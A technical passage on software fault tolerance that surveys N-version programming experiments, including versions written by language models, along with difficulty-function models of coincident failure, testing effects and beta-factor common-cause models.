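Having several versions also helps before a system enters service. In *back-to-back testing*, developers run the versions on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement. This found 31 of 33 faults in a repetition of PODS. It also exposed a fault common to the original programs, which everyone had thought were perfect because the acceptance test was wrong. In the NASA project, back-to-back testing of pairs could have removed about 90% of the faults, according to *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*. This kind of testing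 removes unshared faults first, because it cannot detect an error that all the versions make. Testing in groups of five would have caught four of the seven shared faults.

### Stricter control of the teams

The process that Avizienis recommended, with its isolation rules and written messages, was meant to prevent shared faults. Its best results come from two flight control experiments, one with six versions in six languages at UCLA and one with twelve versions at the University of Iowa and the avionics company Rockwell. Each produced only two similar faults, and no fault occurred in more than two versions. Bishop contrasts this with the 27 launch interceptor programs, which had eight similar faults affecting up to four versions each, and the NASA programs, which had seven affecting up to five.

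The contrast is weaker than it looks, because with more pairs of programs there are more chances to find a shared fault. Six programs make 15 pairs and 27 make 351, so two shared faults among six versions need not mean that teams made the same mistakes less often. The causes of the UCLA faults are better evidence that procedure matters. One fault came from illegible text, and the other from a team's failure to act on a change to the specification. The organisers revised the process to prevent both, and in the Iowa experiment no specification faults remained after acceptance testing.

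After the first of two acceptance tests, the Iowa versions contained about 0.5 faults per thousand lines, and seven of the twelve had none. The average triple then failed about 13 times less often than a single version, or 58 times less often if one counts the voter's ability to correct a version that has gone wrong and let it continue. After the second test, the density was about 0.05 faults per thousand lines, and only one version still had a known fault. In any triple containing that version, the other two would outvote it, so there were no shared failures left to measure.

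The 13-fold gain matches that from the NASA counts but is smaller than the 19-fold gain of the students' triples of 1986. The stricter process therefore seems to have helped mainly by reducing the number of surviving faults. There is little sign that those faults were more independent, although the experiment had so few faulty versions that it was unlikely to show this. Having fewer faults helps because a shared failure needs at least two faulty programs. But putting the same effort into one version would also reduce its faults, so this part of the gain does not depend on diversity.

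### The NASA problem again, in Hong Kong

In 2002 the Chinese University of Hong Kong gave the NASA problem to 34 new teams of four undergraduates, who wrote their programs in C over twelve weeks. They worked from a mature specification, whereas NASA's teams had dealt with errors and corrections in theirs as they worked. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, then ran the accepted versions on 100,000 random cases.

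During development, the Hong Kong teams made many of the same mistakes as one another and as the NASA teams 17 years earlier. Thirteen of the 34 teams shared a fault in the display routine, the easiest part of the program. Five kinds of fault appeared in both projects. One was a failure to cut the sensor readings to 12 bits, which eleven NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams overlooked. An acceptance test of about 1,200 cases then removed nearly all of the shared faults.

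Thirty versions never failed on the random cases. The other four failed 2, 618, 1,351 and 2,760 times. There were 57 joint failures, close to the 63 or so that independence predicts. This is the only one of these experiments in which the total agrees with independence, but it does so because departures in opposite directions nearly cancel. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, three times as often as independence predicts. Versions 22 and 29 never failed together, although independence predicts 17 joint failures. Versions 29 and 34 failed together 32 times, compared with a predicted 37.

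The published breakdown by operating condition explains the first two. Versions 22 and 34 both failed mostly in the roughly 27% of cases where a sensor broke during the run. If they failed independently within each condition, they would still share about 23.5 failures, close to the 25 observed. All of version 29's failures came under exceptional conditions, where version 22 rarely failed. So two programs with unconnected faults can fail together much more often than independence predicts, or almost never, depending on whether the same conditions make both fail.

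The average triple in Cai and colleagues' experiment was about 450 times as reliable as the average single version, not about 15,000 times as they claim. They divided the 57 joint failures by the 5,984 possible triples, as if each joint failure defeated only one. When two of the 34 versions fail together, they defeat all 32 triples that contain both. The average triple therefore failed 0.3 times in 100,000 cases, and the average version failed 139 times. Their second estimate, of between 900 and 20,000, includes the same mistake. They also put the NASA versions' average failure rate at 0.069, but it is 0.0053 when calculated from the counts. The Hong Kong versions were therefore about four times as reliable as NASA's, not fifty times.

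A 450-fold gain is still by far the largest in any of these experiments. The figure comes from four faulty programs and a test a ninth as long as NASA's. One of the four, version 34, contained results that its programmers had typed in to satisfy particular test cases, and without it there would have been no joint failures. A better specification is a likely reason for the improvement over the NASA project, but the language, team size and students' training also differed.

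### Programs from an online judge

All of these experiments had at most a few dozen programs for one problem. The Online Judge, a website that automatically checks programs anyone submits for set problems, has many more. For *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen (2008) collected more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 problems from its archive. He ran programs on benchmarks, which had 2,500 or 10,000 inputs for most problems, and recorded the inputs on which each program failed. He could then form pools of programs with different average reliability and calculate how often a random one-out-of-two pair from each pool would fail.

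Pairs of unreliable programs failed almost as rarely as they would if their failures were independent. Pairs of reliable programs failed on average about a hundred times less often than single programs, a large gain but much smaller than independent failures would give. If each program fails on one input in 100,000, a pair with independent failures would fail 100,000 times less often than one program. With only a hundredfold gain, the pair fails a thousand times more often than that.

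The finding about unreliable programs is partly arithmetic, because when programs fail often, their joint failure rate cannot be many times the rate expected under independence. If two programs each fail on half of their inputs, they can fail together at most twice as often as expected.

Van der Meulen also paired programs written in different languages. This helped slightly, but the languages were C, C++ and Pascal, a fairly narrow choice. He acknowledges that the programs are small, that the programmers chose to take part, that nobody controlled how they worked, and that they debugged by resubmitting until the judge accepted the answer. But the pattern held over many problems, which no experiment with a single specification could show.

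### Twelve language models and 224 problems

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used contest problems to test programs written by language models. They asked twelve models to solve 224 problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, using three kinds of prompt: a plain request, one that encouraged step-by-step reasoning and one that asked for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination of model, language and prompt gave 900 programs per problem. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, but none of the largest frontier systems. The researchers left out problems that were too easy or too hard for an earlier set of models, since almost identical results would not help measure diversity.

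A program had to pass three basic tests to enter the collection, and 40.8% did not. Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes and counted a program, or a vote, as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for votes among three and 0.91 for votes among five. Votes among three achieved 0.43 of the gain they calculated for the same programs if failures were independent, and votes among five achieved 0.44, so adding versions did not bring the programs closer to independence.

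The choice of model mattered most. When one model wrote all the programs, the vote achieved only 0.27 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.24 with five. When different models wrote them, it achieved 0.44 with either number. Mixing languages raised the fraction from 0.37 to 0.44, while mixing prompts raised it only from 0.41 to 0.44. Asking a model to be unconventional therefore made little difference to where its programs failed.

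Mixing models also has limits. The most complementary pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain in votes among three. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, had a reliability of 0.97, below the 0.98 of GPT-OSS alone.

Shared failures exceeded chance by more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary tests. For each pair of programs, Nogueira and colleagues measured how many standard deviations the number of shared failures lay above chance. The average was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, and the share of pairs with a statistically significant excess rose from 65.9% to 71.78%. These numbers exaggerate the difference because the measure grows with the number of tests, and each problem had ten ordinary tests but about twenty edge cases on average. With equally strong dependence, the extra tests alone would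 have raised the average from 2.04 to about 3, so the remaining increase is modest.

The team also read about 650 faulty programs for fifteen of the problems. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same mistake of judging a grid by overall quantities, such as its dimensions, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Nogueira and colleagues regard this as an illusion of diversity. For a voter the diversity is partly real, because two programs with the same misconception can still correct for each other if they fail on different inputs. On other problems the failures coincided. In one case, many programs counted through a loop where a formula would do, and all ran out of time on the same large inputs.

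### What changes from study to study

Four of these collections allow a direct comparison of a single program with a two-out-of-three vote. The NASA and Hong Kong rows below were derived from the published failure counts in the same way as the earlier figures for the launch interceptor programs.

| Failures per million cases | Average single program | Average two-out-of-three vote | The same vote if failures were independent |
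|---|---|---|---|
| Launch interceptor, students, 1986 | about 700 | about 37 | about 1 |
| NASA navigation program | about 5,300 | about 410 | about 46 |
| Hong Kong, same problem | about 1,400 | about 3 | about 3 |
| Launch interceptor, coding agents, 2026 | 387 | 131 | about 0.3 |

The single programs differ in reliability by a factor of 14, but the votes differ by a factor of more than 130, so the reliability of one version is a poor guide to the reliability of three. The Hong Kong programs failed more often individually than the agents' programs, yet their votes were over 40 times as reliable because so few of them shared a weakness.

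The quality of the specification explains part of the variation. In PODS, good programmers worked from flawed requirements, and all the remaining faults came from those requirements. The Hong Kong teams, who had a corrected specification, did better than NASA's. But a clean specification does not rule out shared faults, since the students in the 1986 experiment shared some that did not come from their specification.

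The source of the versions also matters. Using programmers from another university, or telling a model to think differently, changed little. Combining different models helped more, although most of the possible gain was lost. The difficulty of the problem has a less consistent effect. Van der Meulen found that weak programs were close to independent, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that weaker models failed in more similar ways than stronger ones. People who write poor programs may go wrong in many ways, while weak models may fall back on the same few generic solutions, but neither study tested this.

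Every experiment that examined the faults found some that separate teams had in common, and in every experiment a vote did better on average than a single program. Across the experiments, programs also failed together on similar kinds of input: three points whose circle is not the obvious one, a fourth failed comparison among the sensors, a sensor that breaks in the middle of a run, or a number at the limit of its range.

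## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. This alone makes separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams have nothing in common except the problem. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, some months before Knight and Leveson first presented their results.

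### The difficulty function

Teams could write many different programs from one specification, and some are more likely to be written than others. Commissioning a program can be modelled as drawing one at random from this collection. The *difficulty function* θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input x. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with four possible programs, which teams write with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. Only the programs with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4 fail on one of the inputs, so that input's difficulty is 0.6. Difficulty also depends on how the teams work, so a clearer specification could lower it.

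Inputs arrive at random too. The *usage distribution* gives the probability Q(x) that x is the next input. Averaging the difficulty over this distribution gives the probability p that a randomly drawn program fails on a randomly chosen input:

p = E[θ] = sum over all x of Q(x) θ(x).

Now suppose that two teams write programs in perfect isolation. In the model, this means two separate draws from the collection. On a given input x, each program fails with probability θ(x) whatever the other does, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

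P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

The second step rearranges the definition of variance. Here p² is the probability of joint failure if failures were independent, and the variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. A variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur has the same difficulty. This gives Eckhardt and Lee's theorem that, on average over the programs teams might write, failures are independent if and only if all inputs are equally difficult.

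Even if the teams work in isolation, their programs will fail together more often than independence predicts, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each program has a 0.1 chance of failing on a hard input, and that no program fails on the rest. One program fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two programs fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, a hundred times the 0.000001 that independence predicts.

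One program's failure is evidence that the input is hard. Before either program runs, the input has a 1% chance of being hard. If the first program fails, the input must be hard, and the second program fails on hard inputs 10% of the time. In general, the probability that the second program fails when the first has failed is p + Var(θ)/p, which here is 0.001 + 0.099 = 0.1.

This argument also applies outside software. Eckhardt and Lee compare it to tossing two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one set of conditions and 0.6 under another. If the two sets of conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

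The table below keeps the failure probability of a single program at 0.001 and concentrates its failures on fewer and fewer inputs.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Difficulty of the hard inputs | Both programs fail | Second fails when the first has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 100% |

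A designer who knows only how often single programs fail cannot tell these four situations apart, even though adding a second program brings a thousandfold improvement in one and none in another. Low difficulty is also not the same as independence. Programs that failed with probability 0.4 on every input would be useless, but they would fail independently because no input would be harder than another.

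The last column gives the average difficulty of the inputs on which programs fail. Its inverse is the factor by which adding a second program reduces the probability of failure. Van der Meulen found that pairs of reliable contest programs failed about a hundred times less often than single ones, which implies an average difficulty of about 0.01 on the inputs where those programs failed.

Estimating the difficulty of an input requires many programs for the same problem. The 2026 repetition of the launch interceptor experiment provided 48, and 18 of them failed on the same 419 inputs, so the estimated difficulty of those inputs is 18/48, or 0.375. Two or three versions are too few for such an estimate. Littlewood and colleagues therefore regard the model as a reason to measure the reliability of a pair directly, not as a way to calculate it.

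### Adding more versions

A one-out-of-three system fails when all three of its programs fail, which has probability E[θ³]. In the example this is 0.01 × 0.1³ = 0.00001. The third program makes failure ten times rarer, as the second did. If the programs failed independently, each added program would make failure a thousand times rarer.

A two-out-of-three vote fails on an input of difficulty θ with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. For the agents' 419 inputs, with θ = 0.375, this is 0.316, close to the 31% of triples that failed on them. A vote among five would fail about 28% of the time, so adding versions reduces failures only slowly when the difficulty is this high.

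Extra versions make a majority vote worse on inputs with a difficulty above one half. If 60% of possible programs fail on an input, a vote among three fails on it 65% of the time and a vote among five 68%. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting beats a single program on average if no input has a difficulty above one half. If some inputs do, adding versions may lower the vote's failure probability at first and then raise it, possibly above that of a single program. A one-out-of-N arrangement does not have this problem, because one correct program is enough.

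Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty functions, so they made up one they thought plausible. About 99% of inputs had a difficulty of zero, the rest ranged up to 0.1, and the average program failed on about one input in 5,000. A majority vote among five such programs failed roughly a hundred times less often than one program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 100,000 times less often. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion would take 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent.

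### What the averages leave out

The model's results are averages over all the programs that teams might have written, but a project has particular programs. Each has a fixed failure set, and two failure sets may coincide or have nothing in common. Eckhardt and Lee point out that a pair that never fails together does not refute the theorem, just as two heads in two tosses do not prove that a coin is biased. In the Hong Kong experiment, some versions never failed together, although independence predicted 17 joint failures. That result is compatible with a population of programs that, on average, fail together far more often than independence predicts.

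The model treats teams as random draws from a population. Littlewood and colleagues note that this assumes separation so complete that advocates of diversity might consider it an unattainable ideal, yet failures in the model are still dependent. Real teams read the same textbooks and receive the same corrections from a project manager, which makes independent failures even less likely.

A better response is to question the assumption that both programs come from the same population. If the two teams work in ways that make different inputs hard, the calculated probability that both programs fail together changes.

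### Two methods with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to forced diversity. If the two teams must use different methods, A and B, each method has its own population of possible programs and hence its own difficulty function. On a given input, both programs fail with probability θ_A(x) θ_B(x), and averaging over the inputs gives

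P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if those inputs tend to be easy for the other method. The pair then fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

To continue the example, suppose each method has its own hard set, made up of 1% of all inputs, each with a difficulty of 0.1. The two programs can fail together only on inputs in both sets, and on each of those the probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The joint failure probability is therefore 0.01 times the share of all inputs that are in both sets.

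| Overlap of the two hard sets | Both programs fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.0001 | 100 times as often |
| Half | 0.00005 | 50 times as often |
| One hundredth | 0.000001 | the same |
| None | 0 | never |

Suppose two methods each fail only on certain hard inputs, which make up 1% of all inputs for each method. If they have no hard inputs in common, they never fail together, which is better than independence. If they share half of their hard inputs, they fail together half as often as they would if they shared all of them. To match independence, they could share only one in a hundred of their hard inputs, which is difficult to achieve if some inputs are hard for nearly everyone.

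Requiring programs to be written with different methods still helps when the methods are equally good. Littlewood and Miller proved that if a pair written with method A is as reliable on average as a pair written with method B, a mixed pair is at least as reliable as either. In a one-out-of-five system, splitting the programs two, two and one among three such methods is better than splitting them three, one and one.

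Forcing diversity can make a pair of programs fail more often if one method is worse than the other. Suppose half of method A's hard inputs are also hard for method B, but B's programs fail on a hard input with probability 0.5, compared with 0.1 for A's. The mixed pair then fails with probability 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00025, 2.5 times the figure for two programs written with method A. Littlewood and colleagues warn project managers that the most different method available may be too unreliable to be worth using.

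Diversity can also make a majority-voting system less reliable. Suppose that a shutdown sensor has trouble with three equally common kinds of command: long ones, ones in capital letters and ones with accented characters. Programs written with method A always fail on long and capitalised commands, those written with B on capitalised and accented ones, and those written with C on long and accented ones. Three programs by method A in a two-out-of-three vote fail on two kinds of command. One program from each method fails on all three kinds, because two of the programs fail on each kind. The same mixture would never fail in a one-out-of-three arrangement. Littlewood and Miller found simple rules for distributing methods in some one-out-of-N systems, but none for two-out-of-three systems that a designer could apply with the knowledge available in practice.

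### Evidence that forcing diversity works

There is little evidence of negative covariance in real programs. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulty functions for two sets of programs. It was positive in the data from the launch interceptor experiment. It was negative in an experiment where researchers had planted errors in the programs, 13 of which represented one method and 29 the other. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case "rather a contrived one" and note that no ordinary project would have so many programs from which to establish a negative correlation.

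Better evidence supports a covariance that is smaller but still positive. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, mixing language models brought votes closer to independence, and mixing programming languages did so to a smaller extent. Bishop found that the choice of language changed how many faults programmers made but had little effect on which specification and design faults they had in common. A second language rules out some slips, but it doesn't change how programmers understand the problem.

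Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, applied the same reasoning to hardware, extending a model by R. P. Hughes in which operating conditions take the place of inputs. Littlewood expected negatively correlated failures to be very rare in practice, but hardware engineers can at least look for them because they often have failure records for many components of each type under the same conditions.

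Designers sometimes hope to avoid the problem by having each channel measure a different physical quantity. Littlewood and colleagues accept this as a defence against physical failures of sensors and wiring. But people still have to program the response to each measurement, and the teams programming the different channels may find the same accident hard to handle. A claim of low dependence between their design faults therefore needs separate evidence.

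Choosing methods with opposite weaknesses also requires knowing those weaknesses. Engineers may know which mistakes a technique tends to produce, but they seldom know how often those mistakes will cause failures in service, which also depends on how often each input occurs. Two languages and two testing techniques already give four methods to compare, and a favourable result for the languages alone does not show which combination is best.

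### Faults in the specification

If a specification states the wrong requirement, competent programmers will follow it, so in the model every affected input has a difficulty close to 1. Two programs then fail together on those inputs almost as often as either one fails. An ambiguous specification gives an intermediate difficulty, equal to the share of teams that choose the wrong interpretation. This is why diversity protected against most of the faults in the PODS reactor programs, where teams often read the same unclear requirement differently.

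The KeyTrap flaw affected separately developed programs because they followed the same requirement. It arose in the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Servers called resolvers look up the addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC lets them check digital signatures on the answers. Each signature carries a 16-bit label, the key tag, that helps the resolver find the right key for checking it. Different keys can have the same tag, so the standard required a resolver to try every matching key until one worked. It also encouraged resolvers to try every signature. These rules were meant to keep websites reachable when some of their keys were out of date or wrongly configured.

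*The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail* (Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker could exploit these rules by publishing many keys with the same tag and many signatures that match none of them. The resolver tries every combination, so a single response can cause more than 500,000 checks. All the DNSSEC-checking resolvers, software libraries and public services that the team tested were vulnerable. One packet stalled them for between 170 seconds and 16 hours, depending on the software.

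The requirement to try all keys dates from 1999. It was implemented in the resolver BIND in 2000 and in Unbound, which another organisation develops, in 2007. For more than twenty years nobody recognised how serious it was, although some specialists had worried about colliding tags. The programmers had correctly implemented the same instruction, so checking the resolvers against the standard would have found nothing wrong. Schulmann wrote in her announcement, *KeyTrap Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Exploit Fundamental Design Flaw in DNSSEC*, that patched resolvers must either violate the standard or remain open to exhaustion.

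Nobody built these resolvers as redundant channels for one another, so KeyTrap is evidence about shared specifications and not a test of N-version programming. Diversity between the programs did affect how long each one stalled. Failure probability also depends heavily on the usage distribution. Large groups of colliding keys are rare in ordinary traffic and would add almost nothing to a failure probability measured there, but an attacker can send them at will.

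Some early experiments gave each team a different specification to try to solve this problem. Bishop reports that relatively formal notations reduced omissions and ambiguities, but the value of using several specifications was less clear. The specifications may not be equivalent, in which case correct programs will disagree, and they all derive from a single idea of what the system should do. He suggests that functional diversity, such as protection systems that work on different principles, offers some defence against a wrong requirement, whereas writing different programs for the same requirement offers none.

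### Errors that later logic hides

Programs can fail together even if their programmers made unrelated mistakes and no input was conceptually hard. Bishop and his colleagues found one way this happens while studying early versions of the PODS programs. Some pairs of faults had nearly the same degree of dependence, although the faults had little in common and caused failures at different rates. The programs calculated an output by combining several yes-or-no conditions with an OR, so the output was "yes" if any condition was.

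Suppose two programs order a shutdown if any of several conditions is "yes", but one miscalculates a pressure condition and the other a temperature condition. If the coolant flow is dangerously low, the flow condition is "yes", so both programs correctly order a shutdown despite their errors. An error can affect the output only when all the other conditions are "no". Bishop compares the OR of the conditions to a shutter that hides internal errors most of the time. The same inputs control the shutter in both programs, so it opens on both at once.

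The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let e_1 and e_2 be the probabilities that the two programs miscalculate their conditions, and assume that these errors are independent of each other and of the shutter. Let P0 be the probability that the shutter is open, which is roughly the probability that a fault-free program outputs "no". The programs then fail visibly with probabilities P0 e_1 and P0 e_2, and fail together with probability P0 e_1 e_2. Dividing the joint probability by the product of the separate ones gives

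P0 e_1 e_2 / (P0 e_1 × P0 e_2) = 1/P0.

If P0 is 0.01 and each internal error has a probability of 0.1, each program fails with probability 0.001 and both fail with probability 0.0001. These are the numbers from the first example, where the hard inputs are the 1% that open the shutter. The factor of 100 does not depend on e_1 or e_2, which explains why faults with very different failure rates had the same degree of dependence. For the same reason, removing internal errors makes both programs more reliable but does not bring their failures closer to independence.

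In this example, the OR reduces the share of inputs on which both programs fail from 1% to 0.01%, so masking is not harmful in itself. The danger is in multiplying the programs' measured failure rates and trusting the product as the rate at which they fail together.

Any calculation that reduces many values to fewer, such as an AND, a maximum, or a choice between two branches of code, can have this effect. The launch interceptor problem has many ORs, and Bishop's analysis suggests that masking could make joint failures ten to a hundred times more common than if the programs failed independently. The 1986 programs failed together about ten times as often as expected by chance, so masking may account for part of that excess, alongside the misconceptions that Knight and Leveson found.

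Masking cannot explain the shared failures of the NASA navigation programs, which mostly do arithmetic and offer little scope for it. Bishop points instead to the code that identifies broken sensors. A fault there makes a program use too many or too few sensors, and either mistake gives a wrong acceleration. Such faults tend to take effect when a sensor's status changes, so programs with quite different faults fail at the same moment. The difficulty function applies unchanged, because θ(x) counts the programs that fail on x regardless of why they fail.

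### Testing programs on the same cases

Testing can add dependence between programs that were dependent only because some inputs are more difficult than others. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, added testing to Eckhardt and Lee's model by treating the set of test cases as another random draw. They assumed that testers notice every failure and that programmers fix every fault they find.

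If each program goes through its own set of tests, two programs still fail independently on any given input. If they go through the same set, they no longer do. The probability that both fail on input x becomes

ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T)),

where ξ(x, T) is the difficulty of x after testing with the set T, and ζ(x) is its average over all the sets that testers might have used. The variance is positive whenever some sets are better than others at removing the faults that affect x. A set with a gap leaves the same gap in both programs.

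In the earlier example, 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1. Suppose a set of tests has an even chance of exposing the faults behind each of these inputs. An input's difficulty falls to zero if the tests expose those faults and stays at 0.1 if they don't. The results for one program and for a one-out-of-two pair are as follows.

| Testing | One program fails | Both programs fail |
|---|---|---|
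| None | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| A different set for each program | 0.0005 | 0.000025 |
| One set for both programs | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Both sets for both programs | 0.00025 | 0.000025 |

Testing both programs with one shared set of tests improves the pair, but only half as much as testing each with its own set of the same size. Running both sets on both programs improves each program further, but in this example the pair is no better than with separate sets, because a set that exposes the faults behind an input in one program also exposes them in the other. If the programs fail on the same input because of different faults, a test may expose one fault and not the other, and running both sets on both programs will then produce a better pair.

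The best policy therefore depends on costs. Popov and Littlewood recommend the combined tests when test cases are expensive to write but cheap to run, since the reliability gained outweighs the lost diversity. When cases are easy to generate but slow to run, each program should have its own tests. They consider the second situation more realistic than the first, but writing and running tests are usually both expensive, and their model gives no general answer for that case.

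Back-to-back testing has a worse limit, since it cannot reveal a failure in which both programs give the same wrong answer. If every joint failure is of this kind, testing removes only the failures that one program has alone, which a one-out-of-two system already tolerated. In the example, each program's failure probability could fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 while the pair's stayed at 0.0001, and the programs would then fail on exactly the same inputs. Shutdown sensors have this problem because two sensors that miss a command both report nothing. The pair improves only if fixing a fault that made one program fail alone also happens to correct that program's answers on inputs where both were failing.

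Popov and Littlewood suggest that other contacts between teams work like shared tests. When one team asks about an ambiguous requirement and the coordinator sends everyone the answer, all the programs improve on the affected inputs and become more alike. A wrong answer can make every program fail on those inputs, including programs whose teams would have guessed correctly.

Keeping teams apart makes it harder to find mistakes in the requirements, because engineers discover some of them by talking to each other. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 airliner because it would have restricted communication between the software engineers and the system engineers. Boeing used different processors in the redundant channels instead. Airbus used separately written programs in its A320 family, but the aircraft's certification did not require this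 diversity.

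## The beta factor and later models of common-cause failure

Estimating a difficulty function requires many programs written for the same job, or many similar components working under known conditions. Engineers who assessed nuclear reactors in the 1970s had neither, but they had records of how often a pump or a generator failed, and far fewer records of several failing together. From these they built models that summarise shared failure in one or a few numbers. Engineers in many industries still use such models to calculate the reliability of redundant equipment.

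### A single number for shared failure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission brought "common mode" failure into its risk calculations with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Joel Yellin of the Rand Corporation called the validity of the study's procedure for setting the numbers "extremely weak", as quoted by Stott, Britton and colleagues in *Common Cause Failure Modeling*.

K. N. Fleming proposed a simpler method for nuclear plants, the beta-factor model, at about the same time. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* dates it to 1975 and describes it as perhaps the most commonly used approach in any industry. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, dates it to 1974 and counts nineteen later models that extend or resemble it.

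Fleming divided a channel's failures into those that affect it alone and those from a shared cause, which disables all the channels. The *beta factor*, β, is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a shared cause. If a channel fails on a demand with probability p, it fails from a shared cause with probability βp and on its own with probability (1 − β)p.

A one-out-of-two system fails if the shared cause strikes, or if both channels happen to fail on their own. Those separate failures are independent in the model, so

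P(both fail) ≈ (1 − β)²p² + βp.

For channels with p = 0.01, the results are as follows.

| β | One-out-of-two | One-out-of-three | Two-out-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 0.00108 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 |

The system fails whenever the shared cause occurs, however many channels it has, so its failure probability cannot fall below βp. Redundancy can therefore reduce the failure probability by a factor of at most 1/β compared with a single channel, which is ten if β is 0.1. Two channels already achieve a factor of more than nine. Adding a third channel to that system reduces its failure probability by only 7%, whereas lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces it by 45%.

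Fleming's example was a pair of diesel generators, only one of which had to work. Operating experience at US nuclear plants gave a failure rate of one per 1,000 hours for each generator and a β of 0.133. Over a 100-hour mission without repair, a single generator fails with probability 0.095. The pair fails with probability 0.020, more than twice the 0.009 expected if the generators failed independently. With a β of 0.133, adding a second generator can reduce the probability of failure by a factor of at most 7.5, and here it reduces it by a factor of slightly under five.

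Littlewood gives an example from a 1981 report by Bourne and colleagues for the UK Atomic Energy Authority. A two-out-of-three system must fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If failures were independent, a failure probability of 0.018 per channel would be enough. Allowing for shared failures, Bourne and colleagues concluded that each channel would need a failure probability below 0.005. This corresponds to a β of about 0.19, within the range of 0.07 to 0.4 for which they claimed to have data.

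Many safety devices stand idle and fail silently, so nobody notices until the next test. If such failures occur at a rate λ, a device that someone tested a time t ago has failed by now with probability of about λt. Averaged over a test interval of length τ, this is λτ/2. For a one-out-of-two pair tested at the same time, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average failure probability as

[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2.

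The first term describes separate failures, yet it is larger than the square of one device's average failure probability, which would have a 4 in place of the 3. The two devices are tested at the same time, so when one has had a long time to fail, the other has too. Time since the last test acts as a difficulty that varies from one demand to the next. If technicians test the devices alternately, half an interval apart, the 1/3 becomes 5/24. That is less than the 1/4 that independence would give, so changing the schedule produces the negative dependence that designers hope to get from diversity.

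### When only some of the channels fail

In the beta model, a shared cause always disables every channel, so it adds the same amount to the failure probability of any arrangement. Real shared causes often disable only some channels. A miscalibration, for example, may affect the two sensors that one technician serviced but not the third.

For three identical channels, let Q1 be the probability that a particular channel fails alone, Q2 the probability that a shared cause disables a particular pair but not the third channel, and Q3 the probability that it disables all three. Each channel belongs to two pairs, so its total failure probability is

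p = Q1 + 2Q2 + Q3.

A two-out-of-three system fails if any two channels fail separately, if a shared cause disables any of the three pairs, or if one disables all three channels. Stott and colleagues give the sum as

P(two-out-of-three fails) ≈ 3Q1² + 3Q2 + Q3.

A one-out-of-three system fails with probability of about Q3 + 3Q1Q2 + Q1³.

The *multiple Greek letter* model, which dates from 1983, keeps β and adds more letters. Here β is the probability that a channel's failure comes from a cause that also disables at least one other channel. A second number, γ, is the probability that a failure shared with at least one other channel is shared with at least two. A group of four needs a third letter, δ, and so on. For three channels,

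Q1 = (1 − β)p, Q2 = β(1 − γ)p/2, Q3 = βγp.

Setting γ to 1 gives the plain beta factor.

The *alpha-factor* model counts failure events instead of failed channels. The number αk is the fraction of all failure events in a group that disable exactly k channels. If the records contain n1 events with one failed channel, n2 with two and n3 with three, the estimate is

αk = nk / (n1 + n2 + n3).

Suppose a company's records for groups of three sensors contain 100 failure events, of which 90 disabled one sensor, 6 disabled two and 4 disabled all three. The alpha factors are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. These events include 90 + 12 + 12 = 114 sensor failures, of which 24 were shared, so β = 24/114 = 0.21. Half of the shared failures occurred in events that disabled all three sensors, so γ = 0.5. If each sensor fails with probability 0.01, then Q1 is 0.0079, Q2 is 0.0005 and Q3 is 0.0011.

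| Arrangement | Plain beta factor, β = 0.21 | Counting partial failures |
|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-three | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.0023 | 0.0028 |

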